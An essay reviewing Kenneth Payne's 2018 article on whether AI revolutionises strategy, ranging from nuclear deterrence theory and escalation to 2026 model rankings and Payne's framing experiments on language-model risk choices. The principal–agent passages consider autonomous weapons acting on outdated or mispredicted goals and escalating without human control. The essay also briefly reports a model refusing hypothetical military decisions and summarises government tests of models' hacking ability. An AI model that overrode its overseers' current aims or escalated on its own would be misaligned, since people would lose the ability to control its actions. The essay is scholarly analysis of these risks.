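# Kenneth Payne's "Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?" (2018)

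## What does Payne's article argue?

Strategy is the use or threat of force to reach political goals against an opponent who is doing the same. Until recently, only people could do it. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?* (2018), Kenneth Payne, then a senior lecturer in the School of Security Studies at King's College London, argued that artificial intelligence (AI) was about to end that monopoly and might change strategy more deeply than nuclear weapons had. The article appeared online on 18 September and then in the October–November issue of *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London (volume 60, number 5, pages 7–32).

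At the time, the excitement in AI was about deep learning, the training of layered networks loosely modelled on the brain. Programs could win at Go and poker, and one system had beaten an experienced military pilot in simulated combat. The Pentagon was calling AI a "third offset", meaning a technology that makes up for a weakness elsewhere. Nuclear weapons had been the first offset and the information technologies of the 1970s the second, so people were already comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Payne used the comparison partly because strategists had written so little about AI that a good parallel would be useful.

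Payne had been working on the subject for about three years. With Kareem Ayoub, an AI researcher at Oxford, he wrote "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" for the *Journal of Strategic Studies* (2016), where they predicted that AI would soon upset existing balances of power. In a post about that paper, *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015), Payne discussed mission command, a British military philosophy in which superiors say what they want and leave subordinates to work out how. He treated autonomous weapons as an extreme case of this delegation. They act too fast for a commander to step in, and the commander can't write all the instructions beforehand, because people often find out what they want, and how hard they will fight for it, only as events unfold. This is also one of the main concerns of the *Survival* article, where it appears as the principal–agent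 problem, the risk that someone or something acting on your behalf does not do what you want.

Payne develops the argument at greater length in his book *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, which Georgetown University Press published in June 2018. The title of its sixth chapter, "Nuclear Weapons Are Not Psychologically Revolutionary", is half of the *Survival* article's thesis. Reviewers liked the book's ambition but wanted more evidence, and two of their criticisms also apply to the article. T. Greer, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War*, complained that Payne offers no hypotheses or models that would put the ideas on a surer scientific footing. Shaffer (2019), in a review titled *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, called the book "highly speculative", but granted that Payne is open about this.

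### What sort of revolution?

Payne never formally defines the "revolution in strategic affairs" in his title. The phrase resembles "revolution in military affairs", a term for a change that transforms how wars are fought. Metz and Kievit gave the usual definition in a 1995 report for the US Army War College, a "discontinuous increase in military capability and effectiveness" that comes from technology, methods and organisation changing together. In the 1990s the term mostly meant linking sensors to precision weapons. Payne mentions it once, in passing, to say that AI will strengthen advanced states much more than that earlier information revolution did.

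The phrase in Payne's title predates the article. Lawrence Freedman used it, with a different meaning, in *The Revolution in Strategic Affairs* (1998), an Adelphi Paper, or short book, from the institute that also publishes *Survival*. Enthusiasts for the new military technology imagined a quick victory over an enemy who was still mobilising. Freedman replied that most of the technology was in place by the early 1970s and that the larger change was political, because the Cold War had ended and Western states were now more likely to intervene in weak states than to fight one another. If there had been a revolution, Freedman wrote, it was in strategic as much as in military affairs. Freedman played on the phrase again in *The Counterrevolution in Strategic Affairs* (2011), by which time he was Professor of War Studies at King's, Payne's own university. Payne probably borrowed the phrase from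 Freedman, but this is undocumented, since the only work by Freedman cited in Payne's notes is his history of nuclear strategy. Someone else may also have used the phrase before Freedman.

Payne uses "revolution" to mean a change in who or what makes strategic decisions, and how. He admits that scholars agree on little about what counts as one. The futurist Alvin Toffler counted three (agriculture, industry and information), while military historians count many more, often based on new weapons. Payne prefers to count two, and treats gunpowder, steam and tanks as minor by comparison. The first was a "cognitive explosion" some 100,000 years ago, which gave *Homo sapiens* language, empathy, self-reflection and tools, and with them the basis for strategy. The second is happening now, as strategy moves beyond biological intelligence.

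### The argument step by step

Payne does not lay his case out as premises, but it comes apart into four claims:

1. Strategy is in essence psychological. It is the work of "evolved, embodied and encultured human minds".
2. Earlier technologies, nuclear weapons included, changed the weapons and the stakes and left those minds in charge.
3. AI does not decide as humans do.
4. AI will have a growing part in strategic decisions.

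If all four hold, AI changes the one thing that nuclear weapons left alone, and is in that sense the more radical development.

Payne thinks the peculiarities of human minds shape much of strategy, which is a stronger claim than the truism that people make decisions. People weigh losses more heavily than gains. They fight for prestige, and they often don't know how badly they want something "until the shooting is under way". Greer's review of Payne's books cites a Vietnam memo in which an American official estimated that avoiding humiliation was 70% of the reason for escalating. A strategist without a sense of humiliation would have fought a different war, or perhaps none. Greer also asks whether this is the psychology of strategy or only of Western strategy, since some of the biases Payne lists may vary between cultures. That is a fair objection to the list, but it weakens the contrast with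 machines less, because a mind formed by any human culture is still "encultured" in Payne's sense.

Payne bases his claim that AI decides differently from humans on a description of how machines worked at the time. A program pursues a reward that someone else has set. It has no body, no fatigue and no fear of losing face, and it need not share the mental shortcuts that evolution gave humans. Game-playing systems had already made moves that no human would have tried. Payne acknowledges that what would shape a machine's strategy, if human quirks do not, is "a matter of considerable debate". His later experiments with language models bear directly on the claim that AI decides differently.

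### Why the bomb did not count

Payne devotes most of the article's historical work to showing that human psychology still governed strategy after the arrival of nuclear weapons. They are the hard case for this claim because they were the weapons most likely to overturn strategy, and Bernard Brodie, a leading strategist of the time, thought at once that they had. Zellen (2015), in *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb*, retells the story from Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists. Brodie was then known for his books on naval strategy. On 7 August 1945, he went out with his wife to buy the *New York Times*, read two paragraphs about Hiroshima and told her, "Everything that I have written is obsolete." When a colleague at Yale asked the next day where this left him with his battleships, Brodie shrugged.

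Payne answers that "it was not" obsolete, because nuclear strategy was still an attempt to use violence for a purpose, under uncertainty and with serious consequences. Brodie's later work can support either side of this argument. Within a year he was writing that the military had so far existed to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them", which sounds like a revolution. But he also thought that politics would go on much as before. Krepon (2014), in *Brodie at the Beginning*, quotes him as saying in 1946 that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the crises out of which wars develop. In 1959, in a passage that Zellen quotes, Brodie described deterrence in terms that fit Payne's argument well, as resting on "a subjective feeling which we are trying to create in the opponent's mind".

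Payne argues mainly against Robert Jervis, the political scientist who gave the nuclear revolution its standard form in 1989. Jervis held that secure nuclear arsenals on both sides made major war unwinnable and so changed statecraft. He started from the distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces an attacker that retaliation will outweigh the gains of success. Conventional defences mostly work by denial, whereas nuclear weapons work by punishment on such a scale that the loser of a small war can still annihilate the winner. Once both sides have a second strike (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack), neither can be sure that a limited war will stay limited, so neither can safely start one. It follows, as d'Ambruoso (2021) argues in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, that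 a small arsenal deters nearly as well as a large one and that superiority means almost nothing. Jervis meant the word "revolution" literally, because he thought this reversed "the established truths about the relationships between force and statecraft".

Payne accepts that the bomb made punishment far more potent, but he argues that the contrast with earlier strategy was less sharp than this suggests. Denial was still possible, because nuclear powers could harden and hide their own potential targets. States had also long used punishment, sometimes striking first in response to an attack they expected. And some theorists thought a nuclear war could be won. Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation wrote about escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at each higher level of violence, so that the opponent gains nothing by escalating.

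These points are weaker than they look. A state that hides its missiles mostly protects its ability to retaliate, so the hardening and concealment that Payne classes as denial also make the threat of punishment credible. Payne himself later lists both as the way to keep a second-strike capability. The winner Kahn described was only hypothetical. Payne also concedes that the prospect of Armageddon discouraged adventurism on all sides, which is much of what Jervis claimed.

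Payne's strongest reply is that even the best case for a nuclear revolution depends on human minds. Jervis was a leading theorist of psychology in foreign policy, and in his account deterrence works because no one can be sure what frightened, fallible people will do. Payne is right about this, but Jervis could have accepted the point. He claimed only that the relation between force and policy had changed, not that anyone other than humans had begun to make policy.

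Other critics of Jervis dispute his argument on its own terms. The Texas National Security Review (2023) reviewed several of their books together, including *The Revolution that Failed* by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. One argument, from War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, is that if nuclear weapons were good for deterrence and useless for battle, Washington should not have worried about other countries getting them. Instead it spent decades trying to stop them. Such evidence could show that Jervis was wrong about how governments behave, but Payne's case doesn't depend on it or on any of these critics being right.

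Payne's main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In the 1950s and 1960s, American theorists had tried to make nuclear strategy "rational", using game theory to work out how to threaten and use force in measured doses. In the crisis itself, Nikita Khrushchev misjudged how the Americans would react, and John F. Kennedy was deliberate and calculating, but in a way that bore little relation to the models. Payne draws on the tapes of Kennedy's committee and the memoir of Kennedy's brother Robert to depict people "feeling their way forward amid great confusion and fear". He concludes that human psychology still governed decisions even with the world at stake, and that this was not necessarily a weakness. Payne writes that AI finally makes it possible to take the emotion out of strategy, which game theory could not do, and he sees in this both AI's real radicalism and perhaps its greatest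 risk.

The Cuban missile crisis supports the first lesson much better than the second. Fear may well have held both leaders back in 1962, but one crisis that ended peacefully can't show that calmer leaders would have done worse. Besides, the size of the weapons is what frightened them, so Jervis could cite the same tapes for his own argument.

Payne's own book also conflicts with the article's claim that earlier technologies left the psychological essence of strategy "intact". According to Shaffer, the book ends by comparing AI with the invention of writing, which Payne says did alter the psychological basis of strategy. The publisher's blurb says that AI will revolutionise strategy more than anything in three thousand years, which leaves room for the same exception. The article makes no such exception. The book's version seems better to me, although it makes AI the latest in a short line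 of tools for thinking, and not quite the first of its kind.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Payne also has a practical reason for the comparison. He thinks governments facing AI can learn from how they handled nuclear weapons, even if those weapons were not a revolution by his standard.

AI and nuclear weapons both needed decades of research, often at a loss, and both require scientists, soldiers and strategists to talk to one another because hardly anyone has mastered all the fields. Payne first lists secrecy as another similarity, but a page later he observes that AI has no equivalent of the big covert bomb programme. Companies and universities do much of the work, and researchers are keen to advertise their results, so an interested outsider can keep up fairly well. A more important difference is in how the technologies are used. Making a nuclear weapon takes highly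 enriched fuel, warheads and missiles, which allowed governments to roughly distinguish military work from civilian work. AI research can't be divided this way, because the ability to decide well in a complex and ambiguous situation is useful in a hospital and central to a military commander's job. Scientists who want no part in weapons therefore have little hope of keeping their work out of them.

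Payne argues that nuclear weapons raise ethical problems of scale and deterrence, while AI raises problems of control. One bomber destroyed Hiroshima, whereas the firebombing of Tokyo took hundreds. Nuclear deterrence also makes peace depend on a believable threat to do something monstrous. A defence that would save lives may even be dangerous, since it tempts the other side to strike while it still can. Payne grants that an AI weapon might tell soldiers from civilians and use force very precisely, but it would still have to choose between saving the greatest number and honouring a duty to each person. Soldiers avoid settling this in the moment and justify their actions afterwards. Whoever writes the rules for a machine has to settle it in advance, and no set of rules will cover everything. Control is also a problem in starting wars, and Payne fears that automated responses to threats could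 begin hostilities that nobody intended, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden swings in financial markets.

Payne is pessimistic about arms control for AI. States never gave up control of their nuclear weapons, but they eventually managed to monitor and restrict them because building and testing them takes very large industrial plants. AI weapons are harder to control because there is no agreed definition of one or a way to check who has one, and the military advantages are too tempting. He expects the technology to come first, then norms, then law.

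Nuclear weapons also reshaped institutions. In the United States, the Strategic Air Command became the leading branch of the new Air Force, and a permanent security establishment developed, with ties to industry and the universities. Payne predicts that AI will have wider effects, changing employment, privacy and the state's power over its citizens. He also expects it to shrink armies and flatten hierarchies that began as ways to control large numbers of men. He calls this impact "more profound" than that of nuclear weapons. He may be right, but he gives no way to measure it, and his own examples of military habit (cavalry, parachute troops, pilots who prefer to sit in the aircraft) suggest that armies can resist change for a long time.

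### Does the conclusion follow?

Payne's claim that nuclear weapons did not revolutionize strategy is close to true by definition. If a revolution in strategy means that something other than a human mind makes the decisions, no explosive can cause one. The conclusion would hold without his discussion of Cuba and Kahn, so the history illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

Jervis's measure, whether military superiority still produces political results, might well reverse the ranking. Payne expects a small edge in the quality of AI to be decisive in battle, and says that in this respect AI resembles earlier conventional weapons. On Jervis's terms, AI could matter enormously, but it would do so by moving strategy back towards the conditions that existed before 1945.

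Payne's choice of measure is still defensible. Clausewitz and his followers have long separated the changing character of war from its lasting nature, and someone who believes that this nature is psychological has good reason to look for a change in the minds that make strategy. The measure excludes nuclear weapons, but it doesn't by itself make AI a revolution. For Payne's argument to work, machines must both think differently from humans and have real influence over strategy.

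The second of these is the weak point. In the article, AI arrives first at the tactical level, in guidance systems, aircraft and underwater drones. Payne says this will have strategic effects, and gives the example of robot shoals that detect submarines and so threaten a nuclear power's ability to launch a second strike. That would be a momentous change, but it is exactly the type he refused to count when the bomb caused it, because a new weapon alters the options and human beings still choose among them. At this level, only automating the decision to fight or escalate would meet his own standard. He is right to raise that danger, but he presents it as something governments might do under pressure to act quickly.

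At the strategic level, Payne sees AI as an "oracle" that would search very large bodies of data, test accepted wisdom, discard pet theories and find an enemy's weak points, free of groupthink and undue optimism. He expects "considerable shortcomings" in this role to last into the long term. Leaders could also ignore the oracle's advice, or pick out the parts that suit their temper, reputation or favourite theory. Payne's account of the 1960s illustrates this problem: leaders already had cool, mathematical advice on escalation from game theory, but human psychology still shaped their behaviour when the crisis came. A better oracle might have more influence than game theory did, and leaders might come to rely on it so heavily that their approval is a formality. Payne doesn't argue this, so his oracle looks more like a very good adviser than a new kind of strategist.

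Payne's claims vary in strength. In the boldest passages, he writes of AI "supplanting" human judgement and of removing emotion from strategy. Elsewhere he writes that humans need no longer make the calculations, "or at least humans unaided by AI", which is a much weaker claim. The article ends by saying that, for the first time since the cognitive revolution, "human strategy may be shaped by non-biological intelligence". This could mean only that advice from AI will influence human decisions, which was a safe bet even in 2018, but then it is hard to see why AI should outrank the hydrogen bomb. If it means that machines will settle questions of war and peace, that would be a revolution in strategic affairs, but Payne had little evidence for it at the time. In the announcement of a later King's College London seminar, *Shall we play a game?*, he still described decisions about war as having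 been almost entirely human until now.

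## What did the article expect AI to do to speed, the balance of power and escalation?

Payne expects speed to push people out of decisions about force. A human is "in the loop" when a weapon needs someone's approval before it fires, and "on the loop" when the weapon acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Payne thinks fast automated decisions will make both arrangements hard to keep, because a defence that waits for approval will tend to lose to an attack that doesn't. Automation also creates a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe. Once one side automates, the other has to follow or fall behind, even if both would prefer to leave people in charge.

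Payne's one-sentence comparison with trading algorithms suggests where this can lead, though he doesn't spell out the mechanism. One program sells and the price falls, which triggers another program's rule for selling, and the price drops again before any trader has understood the first sale. The market can crash this way without anyone deciding to cause it. Two automated defence systems could start a war in a similar way, each reacting as designed to what the other had just done. A war would also be harder to repair, because a missile strike can't be undone, whereas an exchange can halt trading and cancel some of the trades.

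Payne worries most about systems that can escalate by themselves. A machine instructed to protect its country's credibility might keep raising the stakes until it was too late for anyone to change course. Clausewitz came to believe that real wars stay limited, partly because the two sides run short of means and partly because they fight only for particular aims. If a machine misjudges its users' aims, those aims may no longer keep the war limited.

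This is the principal–agent problem again. Payne says the machine could follow what its users wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what they will come to want. Suppose a government orders its drones to keep a rival's ships away from a disputed reef. Then a collision kills twenty sailors, and the ministers are either furious or frightened. Drones that follow the original order are acting on outdated wishes. Drones that follow the ministers' present wishes have to keep checking them, which gives up much of the speed that justified using drones. Drones that act on what the ministers will want next week have to predict how their wishes will change, and nobody can check that prediction until afterwards.

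Payne doesn't choose between the three, but he says the danger lies in the gap between the machine's solution and the one its users would reach if they had its speed and brainpower. Nobody could apply this as a standard in combat, because the users don't have that speed.

The argument about speed is much stronger for missile defence than for the decision to go to war. Seconds matter when intercepting a missile, but Kennedy's advisers debated what to do about Cuba for thirteen days. Governments have little reason to automate a decision they have days to make. The more plausible danger is that a fast tactical system will start a war they did not choose.

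### A small edge in quality

The first of Payne's four predictions about strategy is that AI will change the balance of power. He expects armed forces that have it to scout, manoeuvre and deceive better, then concentrate quickly and hit precisely. Because slightly better and faster decisions add up over a battle, he expects the best AI to defeat all others comprehensively. Nuclear weapons are different, since even North Korea's crude arsenal can deter far more sophisticated opponents. If AI overtakes older forces fast enough, Payne writes, the world could go from having several major powers to having one "with unprecedented speed".

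Payne has little evidence that small differences in quality between AIs will matter so much. The article's one example of a machine winning a fight is the simulated air combat against a human pilot, which can't show how a good AI would do against a slightly worse one.

Payne also thinks it dangerous that states won't know whose AI is better. He doesn't explain why, but Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers a reason. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should normally be able to find a division of what they are disputing that both prefer to fighting. They may be unable to if they disagree about who would win.

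The numbers in this example are this report's own. Two states dispute a divisible prize worth 100, and a war would do 15 worth of damage to each. If they agree that the odds are 60 to 40, the stronger side expects 60 − 15 = 45 from a war and the weaker side expects 40 − 15 = 25. Together they need only 70, so neither has a reason to fight if the stronger side gets between 45 and 75. Now suppose each believes its own AI is better and gives itself a 70% chance of winning. Each then demands at least 70 − 15 = 55, for a total of 110, which is more than the prize is worth. In this example, no deal is possible once both sides put their chances above 65%.

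They could in principle avoid this by comparing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each side has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it. AI probably makes this problem worse. A state that demonstrates its system to prove how good it is may also show its rival how to beat it, and a boast without a demonstration does little to convince the rival because a weaker state could make the same one.

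Still, uncertainty alone isn't enough to cause a war in this example, because both sides also have to be overconfident. If each gave itself a 40% chance, each would settle for 25 and a deal would be easy. Fear can also lead to war. Powell (2006) argues that large and rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down, because a state that is falling behind can't rely on its rival to keep today's promises once the rival is stronger. In Payne's similar "most dangerous scenario", one power approaches dominance in AI and its rivals take great risks to stop it. He thinks nuclear deterrence would make this less alarming, but only if AI hasn't also removed the ability to retaliate.

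### Horowitz on how AI spreads

Whether a lead in AI lasts long enough to matter depends on how easily others can copy it. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) addressed this question four months before Payne's article appeared. Payne cites the paper in a note but doesn't engage with its argument.

Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. It is an "enabling" technology used in many other things, including weapons. Technologies with commercial uses usually spread quickly. Railways moved armies in the nineteenth century, but they spread because businesses wanted to ship goods, so no country could keep an advantage in them for long. Stealth aircraft have only a military purpose, and very few countries have copied them.

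Horowitz suggests that how long a country could keep a lead in military AI depends on how much the useful systems resemble commercial ones. If they are similar, leads will be short and many countries will compete, as they did in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. Rivals with systems of similar quality might then go back to competing on quantity. If the important systems have no civilian equivalent, as might be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, the first countries to build them could stay ahead for much longer. Computing costs could either limit the spread of AI or allow it. Training a system may be too expensive for most countries, but running it takes far less computing power, and software is easy to copy.

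Payne's prediction of a decisive edge holds only if AI spreads slowly or not at all. He mentions technical barriers and a shortage of experts, which could slow it, but he also describes the openness of AI research, which suggests that AI will spread fast.

Horowitz also disagrees with Payne about what wins wars, because he thinks how armed forces use a technology matters more than the technology itself. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but saw it mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield that could attack by itself. In 1940 Britain and France had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but Germany beat them by combining these better. If AI works like this, a state with the second-best algorithm and a more adaptable army could easily beat the state with the best algorithm.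 Payne's own remarks about how armies cling to cavalry and parachute troops support Horowitz, but Payne doesn't apply them to his prediction.

### Fewer casualties, weaker allies

The second prediction is that AI will let the states that have it use force with fewer casualties of their own. These are likely to be the states most averse to casualties. Payne thinks they might start wars that they would previously have avoided, but they might also deter small acts of aggression that they would once have been unwilling to risk soldiers to reverse. He acknowledges that the net effect is "unclear", so neither more wars nor fewer would be evidence against him.

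Payne makes firmer predictions about alliances. An ally without advanced AI would still risk its own people in a joint operation, so it would be reluctant to fight. It could lend the operation legitimacy without contributing forces, and might become a largely demilitarised client under what he calls a "Pax AI". States that fall behind could instead band together against the leader, though he thinks the gap in quality would make this difficult.

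Horowitz gives a reason to doubt that allies would accept this role. Countries such as Australia and Canada have money but struggle to recruit soldiers, so machines that replace people especially appeal to them. Israel was already funding AI to predict rocket launches, and South Korea had built a semi-autonomous gun for its border with the North. Smaller allies may have good reasons to build forces around this technology even if they depend on a larger ally for some of it.

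### Attack and the nuclear balance

Third, Payne expects AI to favour attack. With mature AI, the attacker's initiative alone might overwhelm a defence before it could respond. He also argues that machines lack the human tendency to value what one already holds, though his later experiments cast doubt on this. He grants that defenders can use the same speed and precision. If both sides have fast systems, it is not obvious why striking first should decide the outcome. Horowitz notes that the machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but helped produce the stalemate of the First World War when both sides did.

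The prediction is most serious for nuclear weapons, which Payne thinks strongly favour the defender as long as they can survive a first strike. A small arsenal has let weak states deter strong ones. AI that finds and hits targets more reliably might make it possible to destroy such an arsenal before its owner can use it, which would remove the protection Payne thinks North Korea gets from its crude arsenal. He thinks AI could even shift the balance against better-armed states.

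Countries usually rely on submarines to retaliate after a first strike because submarines are so hard to find. Payne describes shoals of robots that would wait at the bottlenecks submarines have to pass through and detect tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. He says only that they could "complicate efforts to conceal" submarines, and he is right to be cautious. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to locate and destroy every armed boat at nearly the same time, including any already in the open ocean. But a government that suspects it could lose its submarines has reason to fire early in a crisis, or to automate the decision, even if they are still well hidden.

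### Force at every level

Fourth, the article predicts that AI will be useful at every level of violence, from a skirmish to a nuclear exchange. There is a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons, and both sides would know if one of them broke it. AI has no similar boundary, because the same methods can guide a drone, plan a supply route or help design a missile. Two states that wanted to limit a war would therefore have trouble agreeing on which uses to avoid.

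Payne thinks this could give a state with AI escalation dominance over a conventionally armed opponent, in any kind of fighting. If both states have AI, he instead sees a danger that each will automate escalation because it expects the other to, and he wants people to pay close attention to the goals they set for such systems.

He adds that states won't divide neatly into those with AI and those without, because a state might lead in some military uses and trail in others. This is sensible, but it fits badly with his first prediction. If different states lead in different uses, the contest between "the best algorithm and the rest" may have no clear winner.

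### The technical expectations in 2026

In 2018 Payne described AI as "narrow and brittle", good at its own task but bad at switching to another. He made two technical forecasts that people can now check, at least for civilian AI. He expected the first military systems to be specialists, and he thought that narrow systems might outperform general ones in their own fields "for a long while to come".

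General systems have improved faster than this suggests. Most are large language models, which learn to write and reason in language from very large amounts of text, and many now also handle images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the leading ones matched or exceeded experts on standard tests in fields from law to chemistry, although they still failed at some basic tasks. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six general systems on 34 visual abilities and, where they could, compared the results directly with those of specialised models.

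OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the specialists at detecting objects in images (89.1 against 78.4) and at tracing their outlines (81.3 against 77.0). It did much worse than the specialist at locating particular objects in satellite and aerial images (26.4 against 75.5), and its error in reconstructing three-dimensional scenes was about 2.3 times the specialist's. Payne's forecast has therefore failed for some tasks after only eight years, but held for others. Specialists still lead in several abilities that an army would want for finding targets and measuring distances.

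General systems also differ in their strengths. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), in the summer of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored more than 15 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of repairing large software projects, while Sol led on longer tasks that involved operating a computer by text commands. This agrees with Payne's remark about comparative advantage but fits poorly with his idea of a single best algorithm.

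Second, Payne forecast that the barriers to entry would favour "the US, Europe and perhaps China". He probably wrote "perhaps" because he saw AI as a product of largely liberal societies, with academic freedom and secure intellectual property. China has since become the main challenger to the US, and Europe's place on the list is now the doubtful one. Of the six systems that Rasheed and colleagues chose to represent the frontier, four are American and two are Chinese.

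How close China has come depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as Business Today (2026) reported, says the two countries have "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025" and puts the American advantage in March 2026 at 2.7%. The same gap can look large in months and small in test scores. The two sources also disagree about whether China has ever led, but Payne's "perhaps" was too cautious on either account.

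Payne did not foresee that developers would give away some of the best systems. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can download and run the models. When the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that governments as well as companies would be able to adapt it and run it on their own systems. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had outscored GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models and the best American open model was 177 days behind.

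This looks much more like Horowitz's fast scenario than Payne's club of advanced economies. The ability to use advanced AI has spread much further than the ability to create it. A country that could never afford to train such a model can now use one that was near the frontier three months ago. It still needs a lot of hardware, since K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, and it depends on someone else to release the next version.

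A model can be slightly behind on a general index but far behind in a particular skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The British and American government institutes UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found a much wider gap when they jointly tested its hacking ability. One set of 41 tasks involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable American models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. These results partly support Payne's view that the best systems can be far ahead of the rest, though the test did not set one AI against another.

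Commercial models are much weaker evidence about military ones. Unlike a real enemy's network, the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A drone whose communications are jammed can't use a model in a data centre, only one that fits on board. Systems that manage a battle may rely on secret data and need protection against deception, and Horowitz gave both as reasons why military AI might be hard to copy even if commercial AI spreads quickly. Armed forces may also have systems that nobody outside has tested. The public rankings therefore show that many states can obtain capable general-purpose AI, but not which of them could use it to win a battle.

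## Do AI systems judge risk without human biases, as the article assumed?

Payne's prediction that AI will favour attack rests partly on psychology. He writes that humans are loss averse, value what they hold more than what they might take, and take more risks when losing than when gaining. He argues that AI "is not susceptible to these human tendencies", so it lacks the psychological bias that favours the defender. He cites his own 2016 conference paper on Clausewitz for the claim about humans but nothing for the claim about AI, which he tested seven years later.

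Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes the human tendencies. As *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Each additional unit of gain or loss also affects them less than the one before.

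A small example shows why this makes people cautious when ahead and reckless when behind. Suppose pleasure and pain grow with the square root of the amount gained or lost, and every option gains or saves 0.5 on average. A certain gain of 0.5 then gives an expected pleasure of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a 50% chance of gaining 1 and 0.35 for a 25% chance of gaining 2, so the safe option is best. Now suppose someone is about to lose 2 and could save 0.5 for certain, 1 with a 50% chance, or 2 with a 25% chance. The expected pain is 1.22, 1.21 and 1.06 respectively, so the riskiest option is best.

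In war, the defender usually has something to lose and the attacker something to gain. If both are human, the defender will run more risks to keep a province than the attacker will to take it. Payne expects AI to remove the defender's advantage.

Even if Payne is right about machines, his argument shows only that attack becomes easier than it was without the bias, not that it becomes easier than defence. An AI attacker would still face a stubborn defender if humans ran the other side. And a machine that faithfully served a government averse to losing territory would acquire the same aversion through its goals.

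### The framing experiment

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), Payne looked for framing effects, which are changes in choice caused by describing the same odds as a gain or as a loss. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. He left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often refused to make the military decisions. Each model answered each version of each scenario 25 times, choosing between a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points.

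In the border dispute, these options were to negotiate for half the land, to match the other side's forces, or to escalate. The loss version says that State B has occupied land that rightfully belongs to State A, and that A may lose it for good. The gain version says that B's incursion gives A an opportunity to expand its authority. Across all models, 92 of 123 valid answers (74.8%) to the loss version were to match forces, compared with 38 of 117 (32.5%) to the gain version, and none were to escalate. The loss wording made the riskier choice 42 percentage points more common, although the average payoff was the same in both versions. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Gemini, which shifted in the same direction (p = 0.09).

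Results in the other scenarios varied a good deal. In this table, "riskier" combines the two uncertain options, and the last two columns show how many of the five models shifted significantly (p < 0.05).

| Scenario | Riskier choice, loss version | Riskier choice, gain version | Models bolder in losses | Models more cautious in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 92.0% | 11.2% | 5 | 0 |
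| Border dispute | 74.8% | 32.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Maritime crisis | 75.8% | 45.4% | 3 | 0 |
| Border dispute in French | 75.2% | 60.0% | 2 | 0 |
| Trade route | 12.0% | 17.9% | 0 | 1 |
| Business merger | 34.4% | 37.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Career change | 12.0% | 56.8% | 0 | 5 |

Of 35 pairings of model and scenario, 14 show the human pattern, 8 show the reverse and 13 show no clear effect. Wording affects the models' choices, but prospect theory correctly predicts the direction only for sport and military confrontation. In the career scenario, all five models became more cautious when the industry was in decline. Payne takes this variety as evidence that the models had not just memorised the textbook result. He thinks they picked up different habits of judgement from how people write about different subjects.

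The championship produced the largest effect, but it is poor evidence of bias. The coach is either level or 15 points behind with two minutes left. Someone who cares only about winning should gamble when far behind, because losing by slightly less is worth nothing. (Strictly, none of the options could close a gap of 15 points.)

The military scenarios have a similar problem, because the loss version also makes force more legitimate, since self-defence covers defending your own land but not enlarging it. In one answer to a loss version, o3 called matching the other side's forces "legally defensible". The experiment can't separate loss aversion from respect for law, and it had no human participants to compare with the models. But either motive would make a machine take more risks for what it regards as its own, which the 2018 article said AI wouldn't do.

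The models almost never chose the most aggressive option, doing so once in 720 valid answers to the three English-language crises and 12 times in 245 answers to the French one. Payne suggested that the language of diplomacy had prompted them to behave like a "responsible actor", and called earlier warnings about escalation "overly simplistic".

Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same odds in mathematical symbols, and the framing effect disappeared. o3 called the options equivalent in all 200 trials and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200, although Payne reports 100% for both in the text. When he made them choose, they took the certain option in all 399 valid trials, however he framed the problem. He interprets this as an aversion to variance. But the certain option was also labelled as the first, so a tendency to pick the first of equivalent options would produce the same result.

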